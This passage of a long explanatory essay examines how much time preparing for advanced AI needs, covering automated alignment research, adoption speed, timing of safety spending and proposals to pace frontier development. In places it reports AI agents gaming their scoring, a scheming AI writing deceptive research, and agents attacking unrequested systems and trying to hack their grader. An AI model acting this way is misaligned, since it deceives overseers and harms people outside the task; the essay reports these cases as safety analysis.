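He thinks that studying the behaviour of an existing AI is mostly parallel work, because many people can examine the same system, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. In the worst case, he writes, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before one of them sees how to complete it. He thinks this happened in quantum physics and parts of mathematics. He also suspects that talented newcomers to alignment research tend to start their own projects rather than speed up someone else's.

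Soares made up the numbers, so they aren't evidence of whether the longest piece takes 25 years or two. Readers of his post also objected that his examples of serial work come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide up most of their work. One suggested that people may not need a complete theory, because they could learn to align each generation of AI just well enough for it to help align the next, as long as they stayed ahead of its growing abilities.

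### Can AI shorten the work?

That plan depends on AI being good at alignment research, and there is now some evidence that it can be. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

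For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed ways to retrain the model and tried them out, sharing their results. Each trial took about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept back a separate test for each failure to tell whether a model had improved or had only learned to pass the first tests.

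The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers suggested methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

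Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the people, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The retrained models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, though the drops were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by luck.

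In a smaller experiment, the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was trying to align, as AI assistants might be when they help align a more powerful successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training.

AI suits parallel research because companies can run many copies. In Anthropic's earlier study *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents did 800 hours of research in five days for about $18,000. One person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to work that many hours.

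AI may also speed up serial research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each could run only one experiment at a time, for a total of 40 hours on one chip, and the same AI programmer wrote everyone's code. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much experiment time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

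But the same skill speeds up the development of more capable AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. AI that is good at experiments therefore shortens both the time preparation takes and the time available for it.

Neither kind of research can speed up without limit. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a larger computer lets a lab run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten a single long experiment. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for results. AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the total to seven years, and AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would still need 5.2 years.

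Trammell also doubts that a million copies of one AI would do a million times as much useful research, because they would share blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Who checks the AI's work?

Chen's agents could score every idea within hours, but nobody can score a plan for controlling superintelligence until superintelligence exists. People have to judge whether such a plan is promising, and AI is still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate the proposals again. It kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another researcher would have agreed on an estimated 77%, and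 chance is 50%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about ten percentage points. The experts could also be wrong about which proposals are good, since nobody has carried them all out. Still, most of the models did little better than guessing, even though they were much better at programming than earlier models.

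*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger test. Six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the paper compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked many of the same problems and general methods but rarely proposed the same concrete approach. An original idea could fail this comparison and still be excellent, but experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that matched no human paper.

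Mistakes in alignment research may be hard to notice. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats checking the results as a central difficulty. Checking is harder if the AI is *scheming*, or hiding its real aims, because it could deliberately write convincing but incorrect research. He proposes first using AI for experiments on better ways of checking AI, since people can observe the results of those experiments.

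Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability even if the automated research goes well. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. More dangerous failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them. Researchers also have to notice a failure before they can automate the search for a fix.

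### Why the required time stays uncertain

We can't tell from these cases how long preparation will take in total. A narrow ban took about a year, SL5 may take four to six, and the EU's high-risk duties will have taken about seven. Nobody can say when alignment research will be finished, because researchers don't agree on what they would have to finish. Someone who thinks careful testing and monitoring will be enough may expect the work to take two years, while Soares may think it needs decades.

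Preparation time also depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. A government could pay for secure data centres next year or never, and a lab could have its AI work mostly on safety or hardly at all.

Earlier, we gave L a median of five years and a log-spread of 0.5, for an 80% interval of 2.6 to 9.5 years. A log-spread of 1.0 fits these disagreements better and widens the interval to between 1.4 and 18 years. Under the earlier narrow forecast, in which we are fairly sure that AI is about ten years away, the wider spread raises the chance that preparation will be late from 12% to 25%.

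### Does adoption take decades?

All this assumes that the danger begins when AI becomes capable enough. But an invention changes the world only when people use it, and adoption can take a long time, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its innovation and its diffusion. In an example from a Jotwell review, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, and faster invention doesn't remove the delays in the other two. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields, even if models keep improving quickly.

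Electricity is their main historical example. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from it, because owners needed new buildings, a new layout for the machines, and workers with different skills, as well as electric motors to replace their steam engines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. American hospitals widely adopted a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it at one hospital found that it had missed about two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals test the next system for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was helping with at most 3.5% of working hours.

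The evidence so far fits their account. AI has proved famous theorems, but its effect on GDP and employment remains small, as most forecasters expected. But AI could spread faster than electricity did. Nobody has to lay cables or rebuild a factory to start using a new model, and an AI that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than one that can do a tenth of it. The forty-year figure comes from a single, slower kind of technology, so it isn't a reliable forecast for AI.

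If adoption does take decades, societies will have much longer to deal with some of the effects. Lawmakers could watch what happens to jobs in the first industries to adopt AI before the others follow, and even the EU's seven years might be quick enough.

### The months before a capability spreads

Terrorists don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, so the danger of misuse depends on when they can get a capable model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks society should use the time before then, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes this buffer as the window between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

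In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments should use the delay before dangerous AI spreads to build defences, such as better protection for power stations and earlier detection of new diseases. The first model with a new ability is expensive, and a leading lab can control who uses it, but others then learn to build the same thing more cheaply. She thinks that trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands for good would require intrusive controls and would probably fail.

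Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems companies build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side of the debate agrees that strict controls are burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people will misuse AI, but points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military force. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas a copied model is just a file.

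If a capability arrives at a leading lab after T years and reaches attackers after a further buffer of B years, the margin against misuse is T + B − L. Suppose the buffer is six months and a defence takes eighteen months to build. People then have to start building at least a year before any lab has the capability, because if they wait for the first demonstration, the defence will be a year late.

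The buffer ends at the latest when someone releases a comparable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download. Its maker can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open release. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best models from American companies. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. The gap between open models and the strongest unreleased ones is wider, which gives defenders more time, but only if the labs tell them what is coming.

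Defenders sometimes have only days to prepare. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found by searching the code with models from OpenAI and Google. TechTarget reported that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

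In this case the ability to find such flaws had already spread, since AI models were helping both attackers and defenders. The defenders' only advantage was that honest researchers had found these two flaws first, and it was brief because a published fix helps attackers see what was wrong. Five days seem to have been enough for most important sites, though some attackers may have broken in unnoticed. But website owners only had to install a fix that was already available. Five days would have been far too short if the flaw had been in the hardware of power stations, or if the new capability had been designing a biological virus.

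### Dangers that don't wait for customers

How much slow adoption helps depends on who has to adopt the AI before it can do harm:

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first? | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers across the economy | Yes, perhaps by decades |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | The attackers | Only until they can get a capable model |
| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Nobody outside the lab | No |
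| AI takes control from inside a lab | The lab that built it | Perhaps not at all |

AI companies have few of the reasons for delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The people who build a new model already know how to use it, can start as soon as it works, and don't need a regulator's approval. METR's finding that AI had probably caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that adoption there took months. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI to become more valuable for a lab's own research than for anything the lab can sell, so the most powerful systems might have hardly any outside users.

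Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power. They think an AI in a data centre can't do much to the world unless people let it, and that people can keep control by ordinary means, such as limiting its access, monitoring it and being able to shut it down. This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable AI would immediately lead to disaster. But building these controls is part of the preparation, and so is making sure they work against an AI that may be better at hacking than the people guarding it. The SL5 draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, though many of its defences against spies should help.

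Slow progress inside the lab could also allow some time to prepare. Trammell argues that if labs learn to coordinate AI researchers more slowly than they add them, getting from automated research to superintelligence will take longer than most models predict, or progress may speed up once and then stop accelerating. He says hardly anyone has studied how strong this effect is, so it would be unwise to count on it.

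Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because defenders have to adopt AI too. Nevo notes that they usually have to evaluate a new tool, get it approved and fit it into important systems, while an attacker can try it straight away. While a hospital spends two years approving an AI system for detecting intruders, criminals can already use AI to attack the hospital.

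## When should preparation start if nobody knows the date?

If adequate safeguards take about five years to develop, and transformative AI could arrive next year or in thirty years, people could start now, before they know much about the systems they are preparing for, or wait for better evidence and then work quickly. They could also slow AI development, which would give them more time whenever they started.

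### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most work on AI risk should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it does real jobs, and that nobody has such details about very advanced AI. Money invested now will also grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $1.6 million in ten years, which will pay for more research by people who know more.

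According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in 2019 Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that people had to coordinate anything big in advance. He expected most failures to be easy to notice and fix. For example, if a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon replace it.

Economists say that waiting has *option value* when it lets you choose later with better information. Suppose companies will build one of two kinds of AI, each needing its own $10 billion set of safeguards, and it will take two years to find out which kind. Building both sets now costs $20 billion. Waiting and then building the right one costs $10 billion, so the option to wait is worth $10 billion if there is still time to finish the safeguards.

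Recent history gives Hanson some support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. Amodei has a stake in this argument, since a slowdown in 2023 would have held back the company he runs, but researchers can now observe failures they could once only imagine.

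Acting early can also do harm. European lawmakers proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and had to add to it during negotiations. According to Quartz, Amodei has warned that clumsy rules provoke a backlash and lead to "safety theater", measures that look protective but achieve little. If officials warn of a danger that doesn't appear, people may ignore their later warnings about a real one.

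### When is it safe to wait?

If AI will arrive in T years and preparation takes L years, people have to start within T − L years. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the evidence will come before that deadline. Someone who was sure that AI was at least 20 years away could put off a five-year job for two years and lose nothing.

With a wider forecast, waiting risks finishing too late. Delaying a five-year job by two years changes whether it finishes in time only if AI arrives between five and seven years from now. If AI arrives later, the job will be ready even with the delay, and if it arrives earlier, the job will be late even without it. Under the wide forecast used earlier, with a median of ten years and a log-spread of 1.0, the chance of arrival in those two years is about 12%. Waiting saves $10 billion in the example above, so it is worthwhile only if being late would do less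 than about $86 billion of harm. The true threshold is lower, because this calculation ignores the benefit of having part of the job done if AI arrives within five years.

Hanson would reply that the signs will come early enough. The main exception he gives in *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* is "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely because progress in a field as broad as AI usually comes from many small advances. But gradual progress can also be too fast to prepare for. If AI overtakes the best researchers in 2027, METR's warning in November came far too late to start a job that takes five years.

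Money saved for later may also buy less work than Hanson expects. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, led to a long argument about this. A defender of waiting wrote that solving a problem depends much more on how many resources people devote to it than on how long they take. Others answered that adding people can't speed up some research, as Soares also argues. One guessed that a software team's output is proportional to the time it has multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, halving the time means squaring the number of programmers, so a job that takes 30 programmers two years would take 900 programmers one year.

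The reply also points out that funders can save money for later, but researchers who put off their work don't increase the number of researchers available later. If alignment has plenty of money but too few talented people, saving more money won't help much.

Hanson's argument is strongest for tasks that people can do quickly once they know what they need, such as writing rules for a particular product. It is much weaker for slow tasks, such as designing the secure buildings and chips that SL5 requires. People who want to decide later have to do the slow parts first, or they will lose the option.

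### Which work should come first?

Toby Ord agreed with part of the case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which he wrote for the Global Priorities Project. He called people *nearsighted* about distant dangers because they can't yet see what form the dangers will take. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then find that it was the wrong kind or that ordinary engineers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

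But he thought some work was worth more if people did it early:

- *Course setting.* A group that is working on the wrong problem wastes less effort if it finds out sooner.
- *Self-improvement.* A degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.
- *Growth.* An hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth.* Long pieces of serial research need an early start.

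Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years. He advised spending the next decade mainly on the other three and leaving most of the specific research for later decades. He also wanted some research done early, to check that the danger was real and to attract serious scientists.

When Ord gave this advice, the median expert in a recent survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the period for specific research, which Ord described as "decades", will have lasted about three years. Plans that leave the most important work until last are especially vulnerable if AI arrives early.

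*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more of the specific research early. If AI comes soon, only people working now can help make it safe, whereas if it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute. An extra year of research usually achieves less when others have already done a lot, so it is worth more if AI comes soon, when little research will have been done in total.

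His first model compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem grows with the logarithm of the total work on it, which makes the value of one extra unit proportional to 1 divided by the total. If the early scenario will get 100 researcher-years and the late one 1,000, an extra year does ten times as much good in the early one. Then:

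value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = P × N × R

- P is the probability of "soon" divided by the probability of "later".
- N is how relevant today's work is to "soon", divided by how relevant it is to "later".
- R is the total work that "later" will receive, divided by the total that "soon" will receive.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. An extra year of work on early arrival therefore came out about three times as valuable as a year on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was only about a fifth as likely.

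This leaves out recruitment. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that raising the total work on a problem by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that late arrival had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

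The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each quantity and 153 with the highest. That range is too wide to guide how a budget should be divided, but it shows that a low probability of early arrival isn't enough reason to ignore it. Many forecasters would now put P far above 0.22. R has probably fallen, because many more people are working on early arrival than in 2015.

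Funders have a similar choice to make about money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder that divides its money each year between research, influence over how companies develop AI, and savings. The funder tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The discount rate, d, is 2% a year, to allow for other disasters that would make the work pointless.

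Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. In their model, the best rate was between 5% and 35%, depending on when transformative AI arrives and how difficult the problem is. With a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best spending schedule scored 39% higher than a constant 4% a year. With a median of 2050, it scored 12% higher.

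In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder that will get a warning before AGI arrives does best to spend more beforehand, not to save its money for the warning. They tested this by adding a six-month "fire alarm" period, during which the funder knew when AGI would arrive and could spend a tenth of its money. The alarm raised the score by 36%.

In the model, if the problem is so hard that spending everything now would barely change the outcome, a funder should save until it has enough to make a difference.

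The exact percentages don't deserve much trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five. The model also mostly ignores research that other people would do anyway, which he and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

Saving money for later is also risky. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion among funders who might support such work, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His company, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

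### Planning for early and late arrival

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor decides to carry on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord fears that government ministers will treat AI forecasts the same way and choose whichever date suits them, as long as some expert thinks it possible.

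The mayor can't wait for certainty either. Ord expects us to remain unsure about AI until the changes are upon us, when only hasty and clumsy responses will be possible. Volcanoes often give some warning. In 1991, scientists saw signs about two months ahead that Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines would erupt, and tens of thousands of people left in time. Two months was long enough to evacuate people but much too short to build new towns somewhere safer.

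Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo gave top-expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% after that. Someone who prepared only for the next term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks most governments and academics hedge too little. People already working on AI safety may hedge too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

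If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the world to look roughly as it does now, with many of the same leaders and companies. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. So he advises people planning for a late arrival to consider policies that no government would accept today, and to rely less on the people now in charge.

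If transformative AI arrives late, there will also be time for slow projects. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't know, and hundreds of people now work in it.

Ord once thought there was no longer time to write another book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so that risk would reduce the book's expected value by about 20%. If the book was several times as useful as the quicker alternatives, that loss wouldn't change his choice. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half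 the time after they consider AI timelines.

This calculation depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of arrival within five years should expect the book to keep only 20% of its value. The earlier result, that the book keeps 80% of its value if the chance is 20%, also assumes that work matters equally in every future. If work matters three times as much when AI comes early, because the danger is greater and fewer people have prepared, the total possible value is 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4. The book captures 0.8 out of 1.4, or 57%. Ord accepts that early work may have such an advantage, since AI safety will probably be less neglected later.

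Some argue that most people should focus on early arrival, because safeguards built for 2028 will usually still be useful in 2038, while a ten-year project won't help if AI arrives in two years. That seems right for securing data centres, but less so for a campaign aimed at one particular president.

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than there would be if superintelligence came in 2027, or if it would collapse if nothing dramatic happened that year. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027, so he concludes that people need more time.

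### Would better forecasts change the plan?

Some campaigners for an AI pause think people spend far too much time discussing dates. They would ask governments for the same thing whether transformative AI was two years away or ten, so a better forecast wouldn't affect what they do. They have also seen people give up a promising project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months finding a faster but worse one.

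A forecast is worth getting only if it could change a decision. Suppose Ord could do a quick project worth half as much as his book. The book is the better choice as long as the chance of arrival within five years is below 50%. Evidence that raised the chance from 20% to 35% would not change his choice, but evidence that raised it from 40% to 60% would.

Many decisions are far from such a threshold. For example, companies should protect their models from theft under any forecast described so far. But forecasts can also persuade other people to act. METR's assessment changed many people's minds, although Mowshowitz already believed most of it.

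### Proposals to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Without such tools, governments may be unable to slow AI down even if they want to, though the tools wouldn't delay anything by themselves.

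Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He worried about how much AI had sped up its own development, and about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve alignment.

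*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that put the public at unacceptable risk. A company that finished a much more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones.

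Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports two smaller steps by Anthropic. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it will try a 14-day wait.

The same day, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

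The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says reducing the risk to a very low level would require "many years of slowdown". His group recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international agreement such as its own *AI 2040: Plan A*. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume work as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

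### How much time would they gain?

A 60-day wait would delay each new generation of AI by less than 60 days, because companies can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a lab needs six units of research to build its next model, and it does one unit a month with its old model and two with its new one. Without a wait, the research takes three months. With a two-month wait, the lab does two units with the old model and then four with the new one, which takes four months, or one month longer. If every new model doubles the speed again, the lab loses about another month each time.

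Two groups have estimated the total with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Their similar answers aren't independent evidence, because both used versions of the same model. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

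Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he suspects the real delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay may set one company back a lot and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

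The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Dario Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

To see what such delays would mean for preparation, suppose the safeguards take five years and people start today:

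| Delay to AI's arrival | Unfinished work if AI would otherwise arrive in one year | Chance of being late with a ten-year median and log-spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 24% |
| 4 months | 3 years 8 months | 22% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 11% |
| 4 years | None | 1% |

Four months is enough to finish some urgent security work, but it makes little difference to a job that takes five years. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would help much more, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period wouldn't provide it. If transformative AI were otherwise about to arrive, only a delay of several years, like the one Lifland wants, would be long enough for the five-year job.

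Besides delaying the danger, a waiting period could shorten the preparation a little, which the table leaves out. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, researchers may still use the new model to study alignment, so they would have the better assistant for two weeks while their colleagues in capabilities research used the old one.

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed depend on safeguards rather than dates. If companies obeyed them perfectly, AI could never arrive before its safeguards were ready, however long those took. But it is hard to decide when safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks that, with the present state of risk assessment, governments can't avoid disputed judgement calls about this. His group would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

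### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small rival can't. However, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both positions.

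Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill introduced in California in December that would require a waiting period and limit the computing power used for AI research from April 2027. The bill would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, which would include Anthropic but not a new competitor.

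Competition with China is a harder problem. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. But he thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees. That may justify a few months' delay. However, Lifland points out that America's lead is far short of the many years he thinks are necessary, so his plan depends on an agreement with China.

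Governments would also have to check whether companies were complying. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its staff start using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a *hash* of each new version of a model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change even slightly. For a set number of days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The waiting period would start at ten days and perhaps rise to ninety.

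The hash would prove that a version existed on a certain day, which would stop a company from passing off a new model as an old one. It wouldn't show what the company's computers were doing during the wait. The auditor would need access to internal records, or evaluators inside the company, to check that. This version of the rule would also delay alignment research that used the new model, while Anthropic's version allows such research.

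Checking another country's data centres would be harder still, and governments may need years to agree on how to do it. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty only in 1987, although missiles are much easier to count than experiments on a computer. A pause during the talks would help, but each side would want a way to check that the other had paused. Governments that may want to slow AI down in 2028 therefore have to start developing ways to check compliance now, as the employees asked in July.
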